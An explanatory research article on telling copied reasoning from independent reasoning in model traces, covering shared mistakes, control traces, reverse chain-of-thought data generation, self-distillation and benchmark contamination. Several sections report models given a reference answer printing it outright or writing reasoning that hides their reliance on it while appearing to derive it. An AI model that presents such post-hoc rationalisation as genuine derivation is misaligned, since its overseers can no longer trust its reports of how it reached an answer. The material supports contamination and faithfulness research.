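The fraction in the first line is the probability that both models are wrong if at least one is. κ is 0 when the two models share wrong answers as often as expected, and 1 when they always do.

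In the example, the error rates are 0.6 and 0.4. If the other models make many different mistakes, so that h is 0.1, the expected CWA is about 0.03 and κ is 0.29. If every other model that gets the problem wrong also answers 67, h is 1, the expected CWA is 0.32 and κ is zero. A's and B's answers don't change between the two cases, but they are evidence of a special connection only in the first.

Even with this correction, κ was above zero on average, so pairs of models shared more wrong answers than tempting options could explain. Average κ was about 0.14 both for the pairs whose ordinary writing was most similar in meaning and for the pairs whose writing was least similar. Similarity predicted κ better when it was measured by how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten another's. On this measure, κ fell from 0.17 for the most similar pairs to 0.09 for the least similar.

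### Why models make the same mistakes

One likely cause is that models learn from similar text. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models to make arbitrary choices, such as naming a tree in one word. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers. When asked to pick a word, the models said "serendipity" 46% of the time. How common these words are in ordinary text can't explain this much agreement. If models had chosen among the answers in proportion to how common each word is, the top answer in a category would have averaged 12% of answers, but it averaged 63%.

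Parikh traced part of this in OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers published versions from several stages of training. The earliest version never picked "serendipity" in 199 attempts. After the developers trained it on example conversations, it picked the word 14% of the time. The word appears in only 395 of 2.15 million training examples, and nobody has shown that those examples caused the change. Still, models that learned from similar examples could favor a name like zeta without seeing the reference solution.

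An unusual choice can be common among models too. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were "durian". An investigator who thinks a name is strange should therefore check whether models often pick it when choosing something unusual.

Developers also train models on other models' output. *ReverseMath* (2026) looked at maths problems that models solved in their original form but failed when reversed. Models from the same family failed on much more similar sets of problems than unrelated models did, and the paper gives training on a larger model's output as one possible cause. A smaller model could learn the name zeta from a larger model's traces. If the larger model had the reference solution in its prompt, the solution would have reached the smaller model indirectly, but if the larger model tended to use zeta anyway, the match would not be evidence of copying.

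The question itself can also mislead models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different companies gave the same answer and were marked wrong on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions from the benchmark GPQA. Two of these answers were right but in a different format from the key. The other four came from shared conventions. One question asked for an enthalpy of formation, a measure of energy, and the key gave it per gram. All four models gave it per mole, as textbooks usually do, so they wrote 1900 instead of 11.44. An investigator who saw only the number might think it was too specific to be a coincidence.

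Mistakes in arithmetic and counting vary more. The four models gave the same wrong answer on 14.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro, but on 0.4% of the competition problems in MATH-500. A shared wrong number in a calculation is therefore usually better evidence of copying than a shared wrong multiple-choice answer.

Some models tend to make errors in the same direction. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) gave several models identical counting tasks. When the Llama and OLMo models were wrong, their counts were too low at least 95% of the time, compared with 46% for one Qwen model. If a reference solution contains a count that is slightly too low, a matching count in a Llama trace is therefore weaker evidence of copying than one in a trace from that Qwen model.

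### Choosing the control traces

A match is evidence of copying only if it's rare among similar models working on the same problem, not just among random strings or human solvers.

People are poor controls because they make more varied choices and mistakes than models do. When American students named a tree, only 31% said oak first. If a reference solution and a trace both use an oak as an example, the likelihood ratio is at most 3.2 with these students as controls and at most 1.05 with the 105 models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

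Much weaker models are poor controls too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) asked models to judge which of two answers was better. Their errors had a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between a leading model and a smaller open one. A mistake common among leading models could therefore be missing even from a large set of traces by weaker models.

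The best control is usually the suspect model itself, if the investigator can withhold the solution. This is possible when the solution was in the prompt or on a web page, and Lee and colleagues obtained their control traces this way. A control from the same model reflects that model's own habits, which other models may not share. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found a correlation of 0.80 between the errors of repeated samples from one model and 0.42 between those of different models with similar accuracy.

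The controls need the same question in the same form. Chen gave models 79 GPQA questions, first with a list of options and then without. With the options, at least one model answered each question correctly. Without them, every model failed on the same 10 questions. Small changes in wording can matter as much. In Parikh's study, 30% of the answers were "diamond" when the prompt asked for a gemstone, compared with 88% when it asked 44 of the models for a precious stone.

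Most of the models that could answer with or without reasoning gave more conventional answers with it, so controls for a reasoning trace should also use reasoning. The investigator should also draw each trace separately. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that one model's errors on different questions became linked when the questions shared a random seed (the number that fixes a model's random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt.

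Memorised solutions are harder to investigate because nobody can remove the solution from the suspect model, and the models most closely related to it may have memorised the solution too. Suppose 5% of the control traces for the pen problem came from models that had seen the reference solution, and 30% of those traces use the name zeta. The rate of zeta among the controls would rise from 0.2% to about 1.7%, and its likelihood ratio would fall from 150 to 18, making real copying look like a common habit.

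Models whose training ended before anyone published the solution avoid this problem, but they are older and often weaker, so they may not share the suspect model's tendencies. A sensible compromise is to calculate the ratio with both kinds of control and report the range.

The investigator should also find out who wrote the reference solution. If a model wrote it, the trace and the solution may match because the two models share habits. In that case, the control traces should include some from models as closely related to the solution's author as the suspect model is.

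### A slip that 15% of controls make

In the invented counts for the pen problem, the wrong total of 86 had a likelihood ratio of 100, which raises a prior probability of 1% to about 50%.

Now suppose the suspect is a small model that is bad at multiplication. The investigator collects 2,000 new control traces from similar models, and 300 of them, or 15%, contain 86. If half of the traces with access contain it, as before, then

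> likelihood ratio = 50% ÷ 15% ≈ 3.3

Starting from the same prior of 1%, the probability of access now rises only to about 3.3%. Among 10,000 traces, 100 would have had access and 50 of those would contain 86, but so would 1,485 of the other 9,900. Even if every trace with access contained 86, the probability would be only 6.3%, because a mark that appears in 15% of controls can't have a likelihood ratio above 1 ÷ 0.15, or about 6.7.

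An investigator who compared the match with random two-digit numbers would overestimate the probability of access. There are 90 such numbers, so the chance of writing 86 would seem to be 1 in 90. The ratio would then be 45 and the probability 31%, more than nine times the correct figure.

Several common slips together can be stronger evidence than one. If a trace and a reference solution shared four slips like this one, in four different calculations, the combined ratio would be about 123 and the probability of access 55%. But this assumes that the slips are independent, and a model that makes one common multiplication error will probably make others.

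## What marks remain when the solution was in the prompt?

When a developer puts the reference solution in the prompt, we know the model had access to it, but we don't know how much of it the model copied. Developers often do this when they produce training data, because they want traces for problems that their models can't reliably solve.

### Why developers show models the solution

Rejection sampling keeps only the unaided attempts that end in the gold answer, so it takes a lot of compute on hard problems. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time needs about 50 attempts to produce one usable trace, and it will never solve some problems.

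Showing the model the reference solution saves most of those attempts. The developer adds the solution to the prompt, asks the model for a new one in the desired format, discards the traces with a wrong final answer, and trains on the rest.

Many datasets contain answers but no worked solutions. For these, developers use the shortcut that Lee and colleagues tested. A model writes reasoning towards the known answer, and a student model learns to produce that reasoning from the question alone. Researchers call this reverse chain-of-thought generation.

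On-policy self-distillation uses the solution without asking any model to rewrite it. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, describe the procedure, which repeats four steps:

1. The student sees only the problem and writes an attempt.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, sees the problem, the reference solution and the student's attempt. For every position in the attempt, it calculates the probability of each possible next token.
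3. The training software measures how far these probabilities are from the student's own.
4. The software adjusts the student's weights to reduce the difference and leaves the teacher unchanged.

If a model wrote the training traces with the solution in its prompt, an investigator can look for marks in those traces. Self-distillation leaves no such traces, so any marks would have to appear later, in the student's own output.

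### Models that printed the answer

An early attempt to use reference solutions in this way went wrong. In *OpenMathInstruct-1*, Toshniwal, Moshkov and colleagues (2024) wanted solutions that mixed text with Python code for the GSM8K and MATH training problems. They had Mixtral, an open model, attempt each MATH problem 224 times, and it solved 80.1% of them at least once. They then added the reference solution to the prompt, which in theory reduced the task to translating text into code.

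Mixtral solved considerably more problems when the reference solution was in its prompt, but many of its solutions were shortcuts. Some just printed the reference answer. Toshniwal and colleagues found the shortcuts hard to filter out because they took so many forms.

As a remedy, they replaced the results of all intermediate calculations with letters. In one GSM8K problem, Lynne buys 7 books about cats and 2 about the solar system, and each costs $7. The reference solution calculates 7 + 2 = 9 books and 9 × 7 = $63. In the masked version, these steps become 7 + 2 = M and M × 7 = N. With masked solutions in the prompt and the same number of attempts, Mixtral solved 85.9% of the MATH problems.

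The reference solution to the pen problem would look like this after masking:

> Split each box into two half-boxes of K, which makes M half-boxes. Let zeta be the total. Then zeta = M × K = N. The remaning pens are N − 19 = P. Answer: P.

Masking prevents the easiest kind of copying, because a model can no longer take 86 or 67 from this text. Most of the marks remain, including the half-boxes, the name zeta and the typo. A model that followed the masked solution correctly would get 84 and answer 65, and the developer's filter would discard the trace because the answer key has 67.

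Such filters also change what an investigator can learn from a wrong number. In the invented counts, 10 of the 2,000 control traces contained 86, and all ten ended in 67. If no other control ended in 67, a filter for that answer would keep only those ten, all of which contain 86. Finding 86 in a filtered trace would then give no evidence of copying beyond the fact that the trace passed the filter. The investigator should either compare filtered traces with filtered controls or leave both sets unfiltered.

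### How strongly does a known answer steer a trace?

Later developers have often left the answer visible and told the model to hide it, typically with an instruction such as "Reason step by step, but do not reveal the answer until the end." Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, tested whether this works. Post-hoc rationalisation means justifying an answer the model already has instead of deriving it.

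They used three measures. The first, lexical anchoring, takes the words of the reference response that don't occur in the question and calculates what share of them reappear in the trace, giving rare words more weight:

> lexical anchoring = Σ idf(w) × min(count of w in trace, count of w in response) ÷ Σ idf(w) × count of w in response

The weight idf(w) is high for words that occur in few responses. Like a search for marks, this measure ignores words that came from the question and favors rare ones, but it calculates rarity across responses to all sorts of questions. "Half-box" would get a high weight even if every solver of the pen problem used it, whereas control traces would show that it was common.

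Trajectory anchoring measures how much more predictable each next token becomes when the model can see the answer. H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's prediction:

> trajectory anchoring = average over all tokens of [H(next token, answer hidden) − H(next token, answer visible)]

The third measure, probabilistic anchoring, is about how much easier the finished trace makes it to predict the response. If ℓ is the average log-probability of the response's tokens, then

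> probabilistic anchoring = [ℓ(with trace) − ℓ(without trace)] ÷ −ℓ(without trace)

For example, if the trace raises ℓ from −2 to −0.5, the score is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. A high score alone isn't evidence of copying, because a sound derivation also makes its conclusion easy to predict.

Peng and colleagues took 10,000 questions users had asked chatbots, generated good responses to them, and had Qwen3-4B-Thinking write the missing reasoning under several prompts. They scored 5,000 traces per prompt. In the scores below, traces written without the answer set the low end of the scale, and the response itself, used as the trace, sets the high end.

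| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the question to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Don't reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, with a threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an abstract outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the shared wording but increased the answer's influence on each next token. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who can't stop thinking of a white bear after being told not to. The comparison is a guess about the cause, since the entropies show only that the answer affected the predictions.

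This makes copying harder to detect from the text alone, because the visible overlap went down while the hidden influence went up. Two models that rated how much 500 traces depended on the answer disagreed about the effect of the hiding instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the traces with the instruction a slightly higher average than the ordinary ones (3.59 against 3.56), while GPT-5.4 gave them a lower one (4.38 against 4.48).

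The outline worked better on all three measures. The model first lists the function of each step, such as planning or inference, with a short description that leaves out values ("calculate the ratio" rather than "calculate 0.5"). It then writes the full trace from that outline. The outline should remove wrong numbers and odd names, but it could easily preserve an arbitrary order of steps or a detour, because the model bases it on the reference response.

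### Stating an answer, acknowledging it and using it

A trace can contain the supplied answer even if the model didn't rely on it. *CoTranslator* (Tang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric that separates several things a model can do with an answer in its prompt. The examples here are invented and use the pen problem, whose answer key lists 67.

| What the trace does | Example |
|---|---|
| States the answer | "This leaves 67 pens." |
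| Acknowledges that somebody supplied it | "The expected answer is 67." |
| Uses it as a shortcut | "The expected answer is 67, so the total must be 67 + 19 = 86." |

The rubric also covers whether the trace contains a complete derivation that doesn't assume the answer. A trace can mention the answer at the start and still contain such a derivation. Checking the result against the supplied answer after a full derivation doesn't count as a shortcut, but choosing a method because it leads to that answer does. GPT-6-Luna applied the rubric and had to support every positive finding with an exact quotation from the trace.

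The rubric requires positive evidence that the answer came from outside. This makes the findings easy to check but probably misses some shortcuts, because a model that silently works backwards from 67 may leave no such evidence.

The last example in the table also shows why a shared wrong number can be ambiguous. A model that saw only the answer, 67, could get 86 by adding 19. The 86 would still be evidence of access, but an investigator couldn't use it to tell whether the model had seen the full solution or just the answer. The half-boxes and the name zeta would be better for that, since nobody can deduce them from 67.

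Tang and colleagues wrote the rubric to evaluate a different remedy for post-hoc rationalisation. They first had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write traces with the answer in view, instructing it to hide the answer. For about 35,700 problems, they paired each of these traces with one in which the same model had reached the right result without seeing the answer. They trained a smaller model, the translator, to turn the first kind of trace into the second, without giving it the question or the answer separately from the trace. They then used it to translate traces for about 285,500 problems.

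Scored with the rubric, the translated traces had fewer acknowledgements of an expected answer and fewer shortcuts, and more of them contained a complete derivation. The same was true when Kimi-K3 wrote the original traces. Acknowledgements and shortcuts remained frequent when the model was instead threatened with punishment for leaking the answer.

Kimi-K3 also referred more often than DeepSeek to the instruction to hide the answer. A phrase such as "I mustn't reveal the answer yet" would be excellent evidence that the model had access to the solution, because control traces would almost never contain it. This holds even though the phrase matches nothing in the reference solution. But it wouldn't show that the model had copied any particular step.

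The translation also made the traces better training material. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 21.7% on six maths benchmarks after training on DeepSeek's original traces, 27.5% after training on the translated ones and 27.2% with rejection sampling. With Kimi-K3's traces, translation raised the average from 7.4% to 26.2%. Simple rewording can't explain these gains, because the student's average fell from 17.6% to 7.4% in a separate test where Tang and colleagues asked the small model to refine the traces without training it on pairs.

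The outline method did much worse here than in the tests by Peng and colleagues. The same student averaged only 7.7% after training on traces that began with an outline. Tang and colleagues point out that the method was originally for following instructions rather than maths. Low anchoring scores therefore don't guarantee that a trace contains useful reasoning.

For someone looking for marks, translation adds another round of rewording between the supplied material and the student's training data. These prompts contained only final answers, so features of a worked solution couldn't have come from them even without translation.

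### A blind audit of traces that had the full solution

In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) examined what models do when given a complete worked solution. They mainly studied self-distillation, in which the teacher only scores text, but they also had the teacher write its own solutions. They told it to understand the reference solution but "not copy or paraphrase it", and then to derive the answer in its own words.

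Qiu and Agarwal had three Qwen3 models of different sizes attempt 2,242 problems from the hardest level of MATH, 12 times each without help. For each model, they kept only the problems it got wrong all 12 times, which left 111 for the smallest model, 44 for the middle one and 35 for the largest. Each model then made four new attempts at each of its remaining problems under each of three conditions. The table shows how often these attempts succeeded.

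| Model | No solution | Another problem's solution | The right solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.9% | 1.1% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.1% | 1.7% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 1.4% | 58.6% |

The solutions to other problems came from the same subject and had a similar length but hardly helped, so the models must have used the content of the right solution. These figures don't show whether the models copied it or took a hint from it and did the rest themselves.

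To find out, Qiu and Agarwal selected 225 pairs of answers to problems from this level of MATH, 75 for each model size. One answer in each pair came from a prompt with the solution and the other from a prompt without it. They used the recorded results to select the pairs, so the sample was not random. In a companion audit with the same protocol, 150 of the 225 pairs were apparent improvements, in which only the answer given with the solution in the prompt was right. In the other 75, both answers were wrong.

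GPT-5.6-Sol then compared the two answers in each pair. It had the problem and the worked solution, but the answers were in random order and it wasn't told which prompt had produced each answer. It completed the comparison for 219 of the pairs and confirmed an improvement in 105.

Of those 105 improved answers, 35 (33.3%) closely reproduced the supplied solution. GPT-5.6-Sol used this label when the successful answer differed from the other mainly by following distinctive steps of the reference solution. In another 23 cases the main difference was a new strategy, and in 12 it was a local repair to the original approach. The remaining 35 improvements included answers that imported a decisive intermediate result.

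Each answer could have only one of these labels, so the 35 close reproductions don't include every answer that borrowed something. A separate label recorded whether the successful answer was self-contained, meaning that it adequately justified its own reasoning. Only 48 of the 105 (45.7%) were self-contained, and the other 57 relied on material from the reference solution without supporting it properly.

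A self-contained answer can still be copied. If a model copied and explained every step of a solution, its answer could be self-contained and closely reproduce the solution. An answer that merely asserted one borrowed number might neither be self-contained nor closely reproduce the solution.

The 33.3% applies only to confirmed improvements in a selected sample, and one judge assigned the labels, so it is not a general rate of copying when models have the solution. In the companion audit, which used problems from the OpenThoughts dataset, only 4 of 40 confirmed improvements (10.0%) closely reproduced the solution, and 35 (87.5%) were self-contained. One possible explanation for the difference is that models copy more when they have little chance of solving the problem themselves.

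The label "distinctive" is also weaker evidence than it sounds. GPT-5.6-Sol labeled steps distinctive after reading the solution, and nobody counted how often independent solvers take the same steps. On a hard problem with only one practical method, a correct solver would have to follow the reference solution closely. The label therefore reasonably describes how the answers looked, but it doesn't provide a likelihood ratio.

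### Why known access makes the calculation easier

Experiments like this come closer than any other setting to providing the data needed for the likelihood ratio. The investigator knows which traces were written with access to the solution, and so can measure how often marks appear in them instead of assuming a rate. The same model can also write the control traces, as it did for Lee and colleagues.

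A second kind of control is a prompt with another problem's solution. Any worked solution in the prompt might make a model write more like a textbook, with more defined variables and intermediate steps. Suppose half-boxes appear in 60% of traces with the right solution, 2% of traces with no solution and 6% of traces with another problem's solution. The half-boxes then have a likelihood ratio of 30 compared with no solution, but only 10 compared with another problem's solution. The ratio of 10 is the better measure of copying from this particular solution, because the ratio of 30 includes the effect of having any solution in the prompt. The investigator must check that the substitute solution doesn't contain the same marks.

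Because the developer controls the prompt, an investigator can also change the solution in it and see whether the trace changes too, as a later section explains.

Even here, hard problems can leave an investigator with almost no correct controls to compare with correct traces. Qiu and Agarwal's percentages imply that the three models produced about 375 correct answers when the prompt contained the right solution, but only about 15 when it contained no solution. Wrong attempts can still show how often a model uses the name zeta or makes a particular typo. They are much less useful for judging a step near the end of a proof, because a failed attempt may never get that far. For such steps, the investigator would need controls from a stronger model that can solve the problem, though its habits may differ.

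In the MATH audit, answers written with the solution in view were also 35% to 42% shorter on average. A short trace could be weak evidence of access to a solution, but it would not indicate which one.

### Does the student learn what the teacher saw?

A student trained directly on traces that contain marks can memorise the marks like any other text. Self-distillation makes this harder because the student never sees the reference solution or anything written from it. It learns only from differences between its own probabilities and the teacher's.

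Suppose the student has written "Let" while working on the pen problem. The teacher has read the reference solution and gives zeta a 30% chance of coming next, while the student gives it 0.2%. The loss at this position, which training tries to reduce, is

> Σ min(p_T × ln(p_T ÷ p_S), cap), summed over all possible next tokens

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. If zeta is a single token, its term would be 0.3 × ln(150), or about 1.5. Qiu and Agarwal capped each term at 0.05, following a common version of the method. Once a term is above the cap, a small change in the student's probability no longer affects it, so it gives the student no push towards zeta. If the teacher gave zeta only a 1% chance, the term would be about 0.016, and training would raise the student's probability. The cap therefore blocks the most blatant leaks of a single word but lets weaker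 ones through.

Several experiments suggest that students learn little from the reference solutions. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* trained a Qwen3-8B student on 10,000 maths problems. With a teacher that answered without extended thinking, the student's average score on four benchmarks rose from 35.6% to 59.5% when the teacher saw the correct solutions, and to 67.6% when it saw solutions to other problems instead. With a teacher that used extended thinking, the student averaged 59.4% when the teacher saw the correct solutions and 60.3% when it saw none.

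Qiu and Agarwal also got large gains without showing solutions to the teachers. They trained students that answered without a separate thinking stage, using teachers that had one. On new problems, the two larger students gained 16 to 23 points when the teacher saw only the problem, compared with 6 to 11 points when it also saw the solution. The students may mainly have learned to reproduce, without the thinking stage, what the same model could already do with it.

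*Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason for such results. The teacher's probabilities were very similar with and without the reference solution. If the solution barely changes the teacher's predictions, the student can't learn much from it.

But these experiments mostly measured accuracy on new problems, where the details of an old solution wouldn't help. A student could have picked up zeta from the pen solution without improving on any benchmark. The evidence for leakage comes mainly from the training problems.

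Qiu and Agarwal tested the effect of showing the teacher the solution when both teacher and student think before answering. If the teacher sees only the problem, the two start out identical, so the student has nothing to learn from the teacher. Adding the solution raised the student's accuracy on the training questions by 2.8 to 7.4 points after about 16 passes through them. Something from the solutions must therefore have reached the student, although it may have been a general method rather than the details of any one solution.

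Adhinarta and colleagues found clearer signs of memorisation in a related method called SDPO. Its original evaluation on coding problems had used the same problems for training and testing, so they trained on half the problems and tested on the other half as well. With SDPO, Qwen3-8B improved by 23.1 points on its training problems but lost 2.5 points on the new ones, where ordinary reinforcement learning gained 3.7. The SDPO models also wrote fewer structurally different programs for each training problem, which Adhinarta and colleagues take as a sign of memorisation.

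The teacher in SDPO is given a successful program that the student wrote, along with error messages. If the student later repeats an odd variable name from that program, it is repeating its own work, so the repetition doesn't mean it had memorised a human reference solution. An investigator who found the same name in a human reference solution would need another explanation for the match.

Developers who try to reduce leakage also report finding it. Robert and Qader describe a method that first shows the teacher only half of the reference reasoning and treats the resulting predictions as a safe target. It then adds 60% of the further change that the full solution would cause. Shortcuts fell by more than 20%. Another method shows the teacher the answer without the problem to identify which predictions depend on the answer alone, then removes their contribution from the training signal.

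Self-distillation seems to be a poor way to teach a student the reasoning in a reference solution, but the student may still absorb fragments of solutions to its training problems. None of these studies counted individual marks in the students' traces, so nobody knows how often a name like zeta ends up in them. A direct test would train two students on the same problems, one with a teacher that sees the matching solutions and one with a teacher that sees solutions to other problems. Both students would then solve the training problems unaided, and the researchers would count how often each reproduced the marks of the matching solutions.

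## What does it mean when a model gives a benchmark's wrong answer?

A model that gives the same wrong answer as a benchmark's key may have memorised the key. This is the examiners' argument about shared mistakes, and it is most useful when outsiders don't know what the model saw in training. Xu and colleagues count seeing only a benchmark's questions as a separate kind of exposure. That wouldn't teach a model which wrong answers the key contains, so giving those answers is evidence that the model saw the key too.

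### How many keys are wrong?

Experts have re-annotated part of MMLU in a corrected set called MMLU-Redux. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, matched this re-annotation to 5,984 MMLU questions and found that the experts had flagged errors in 374 of them, or 6.25%. The rate was 4.70% in science and mathematics subjects and 6.98% in the others.

Some flagged questions are flawed themselves, rather than having a wrong key. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked questions from fifteen older benchmarks to produce "platinum" versions with as few errors as possible. Among 300 GSM8K problems, they removed 26 bad questions but found only one good question with a wrong key. Of the 3,062 questions in the fourteen benchmarks for which they counted both, they removed 310 as bad and corrected the keys of 26.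 One bad question has ten cattle stalls in its first sentence and twenty in its second. It has no clearly right answer, so a match with its key is weak evidence of memorisation.

Harder benchmarks can contain many more errors. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from many fields. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, accepted only 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. A question could also fail for an ambiguous statement or a missing condition, so these counts don't show how many reference answers were wrong. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, closely reviewed 99 of the physics questions and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible.

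Auditors often find wrong keys by checking questions where models disagree with the key. Vendrow and colleagues inspected only questions that at least one model had got "wrong". *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, checked exam questions on which at most one model matched the key, and found two wrong keys in a high-school exam. Neither method can find a wrong key that every model matches, as would happen if every model had memorised it. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that their counts are therefore lower bounds. Someone investigating memorisation should ask experts to check the keys without seeing any model's answers.

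### A score that is too high

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and 60 wrong keys. A solver that always finds the truth will score 940, because the key marks it wrong on the other 60. A model that scores 970 must therefore have matched at least 30 wrong keys. For a benchmark with N questions and W wrong keys, a model with S points must have

> matches with wrong keys ≥ S − (N − W)

This minimum assumes that the model correctly answered every question whose key is correct. If it correctly answered 98% of those questions, or 921, it had to match 49 wrong keys to reach 970.

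Applying the formula to a published score requires only the number of wrong keys, but that number has to be right. If 30 of the 60 questions are actually ambiguous, with two defensible answers each, a perfect solver might match about half of those 30 keys and score 955. The ceiling is also too high to be much use on some benchmarks. It would be 99.7% on GSM8K if one key in 300 were wrong, compared with about 84% on the 99 physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed.

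A score below the ceiling doesn't show that the model is uncontaminated. A model could match 40 wrong keys, miss 80 of the other questions and score 900. An investigator who knows which keys are wrong should count the matches directly.

### How many matches are suspicious?

A score of 970 proves that the model matched at least 30 wrong keys, but it could have made those mistakes independently. To judge how likely that is, the investigator needs to know how often control models match the same wrong keys.

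Random guessing is a poor comparison because people who write wrong keys tend to choose tempting answers. A model that picked one of four options at random would match 15 of the 60 wrong keys on average, and 30 or more only about once in 37,000 attempts. But suppose comparable models that haven't seen the key match 40% of the wrong keys, or 24 on average. By the same binomial calculation, 30 or more matches would then occur about 7.5% of the time, which is hardly suspicious.

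Since one misconception could produce several matches, it's safer to count the matches for each control model and see how many controls reach 30.

Matching the key's wrong answer is stronger evidence of copying when models that haven't seen the key rarely give that answer. Suppose 40 independent control models never give the key's wrong answer on 10 of the 60 questions. By the 3 ÷ n rule, the true rate for each of these answers could be as high as 7.5%. Even at that rate for all ten, a model that hadn't seen the key would match six or more only about once in 35,000 attempts, provided the matches were independent. Six such matches would be far stronger evidence than the 30 in the earlier example. The investigator must choose the ten questions from the controls' answers alone, before looking at the suspect model's.

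Models usually don't match wrong keys. Paquin and Jain estimated the difficulty of every MMLU question from the answers of 1,000 open models. Fewer models gave the listed answer to the flagged questions, which rated almost 2 points harder than the others on a scale where the standard deviation across questions is 2.24. Zhai and colleagues found that eight leading models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher on the faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam after errors in the questions or listed answers were corrected. Part of that gain may come from clearer questions, but it suggests that the models' correct answers had often been marked wrong under the old key.

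### Innocent reasons for a match

If a question is ambiguous, a model can match the key by interpreting the question the way its author did. Yeadon and colleagues discarded a question that used Basquin's law, which relates repeated stress to the number of cycles a material can survive. The answer depended on an unstated maximum number of cycles. The key used 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard. To test whether ambiguity explains a match, an investigator can state the assumption in the question. If the question specifies 1 million cycles and the model still gives the answer for 10 million, ambiguity no longer explains the match.

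A model and a key's author can also make the same mistake. Vendrow and colleagues give an example from SVAMP, a set of simple word problems. Someone has 28 cookies split equally among 14 bags. The question is how many bags of cookies there are, so the answer is 14, but the key gives 2, the number of cookies in each bag. That number would be a more natural thing to ask for, and a model that reads the question carelessly could answer 2 without having seen the key.

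The origin of the wrong answer matters too. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces some wrong labels to older automatic judges and others to mistakes in a benchmark's source. If a model wrote the key, the controls should include models related to it. If the mistake came from a textbook or website, the benchmark and the model being tested may both have taken it from there. An investigator should look for the wrong answer in material older than the benchmark. If it was already widespread, models trained before the benchmark existed should often give it too.

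Finally, a grader may have marked the model's correct answer as matching a wrong key. The BrowseComp key, for example, reportedly spells Smollett with one t. A lenient grader would accept the correct spelling, and an investigator relying on the score-ceiling argument would then conclude that the model had given the misspelled answer. The investigator can check for this by comparing the model's actual answers with the key.

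A benchmark's wrong answer can also mislead a model that judges the traces. Yeadon and colleagues asked seven models to look for errors in traces that ended in a wrong answer. When the prompt presented that wrong answer as known to be correct, the models flagged errors 65.9 percentage points less often than when it gave the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than when it gave no answer. A model that judges whether a trace's reasoning supports its conclusion therefore shouldn't see the benchmark's wrong key.

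### Older models and changed questions

Models trained before a benchmark existed can serve as controls, but suitable ones are scarce. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) looked for them in a dataset of 12 models and 11 benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, no model was old enough. A larger dataset of 69 models contained a few that were, but they were too weak to compare fairly with the newer ones.

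An alternative is to reword the questions. Xiao and Cheng tested this method on copies of Llama 2 that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. For each copy, they measured how much better it did on the original questions than on reworded ones, then subtracted the same difference for the clean base model. The result averaged 18.7 percentage points for copies trained on the test questions and −1.2 for two copies trained only on the benchmark's legitimate training questions.

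Rewording can also change how hard a question is. On HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the most plausible ending to a passage, even the clean models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded version. Without the correction for the base model, Xiao and Cheng would have found contamination almost everywhere. The method also missed copies trained on the reworded questions, although comparing those questions with newly written ones revealed those copies.

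A misconception should usually survive rewording, while a memorised answer may disappear. Changing the numbers gives a clearer result. Suppose the cookie problem now has 15 bags and 45 cookies:

| Answer | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 15 | The model understood the question |
| 3 | The model divided the cookies by the bags, which gives 2 in the original problem |
| 2 | The model repeated the old answer |

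An answer of 3 doesn't rule out copying, because the model could have memorised a worked solution and repeated its method with the new numbers. An answer of 2 is much harder to explain without memorisation, especially if control models don't give it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test of whether memorisation had raised the model's score on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. Anthropic had found most of the benchmark's questions and answers in its training data. Its staff changed 100 questions so that each had a different right answer, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview scored higher on the changed questions than on the originals, as did a model from Google and one from OpenAI. Anthropic concluded that memorisation had probably contributed little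 to the original score. Counting how often the models still gave the old answers would have tested this more directly.

### Do models repeat wrong published labels?

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) investigates this using a task in which a system chooses a word's meaning from a dictionary's list. In one sentence, American companies won stakes in two of ten "auctioned fields". The published label for "fields" was the sense meaning enclosed pieces of land, but these were oil fields. Three professional lexicographers reviewed disputed labels like this one, and the researchers changed 211 labels where at least two of the three agreed on a different meaning.

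If a model had memorised the published labels, correcting them should have lowered its score on these 211 items. The table shows how often each system's answer matched only the published label or only the corrected one.

| System | Right only under the old key | Right only under the corrected key |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 190 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 | 177 |
| ConSeC | 79 | 113 |
| BEM | 79 | 95 |

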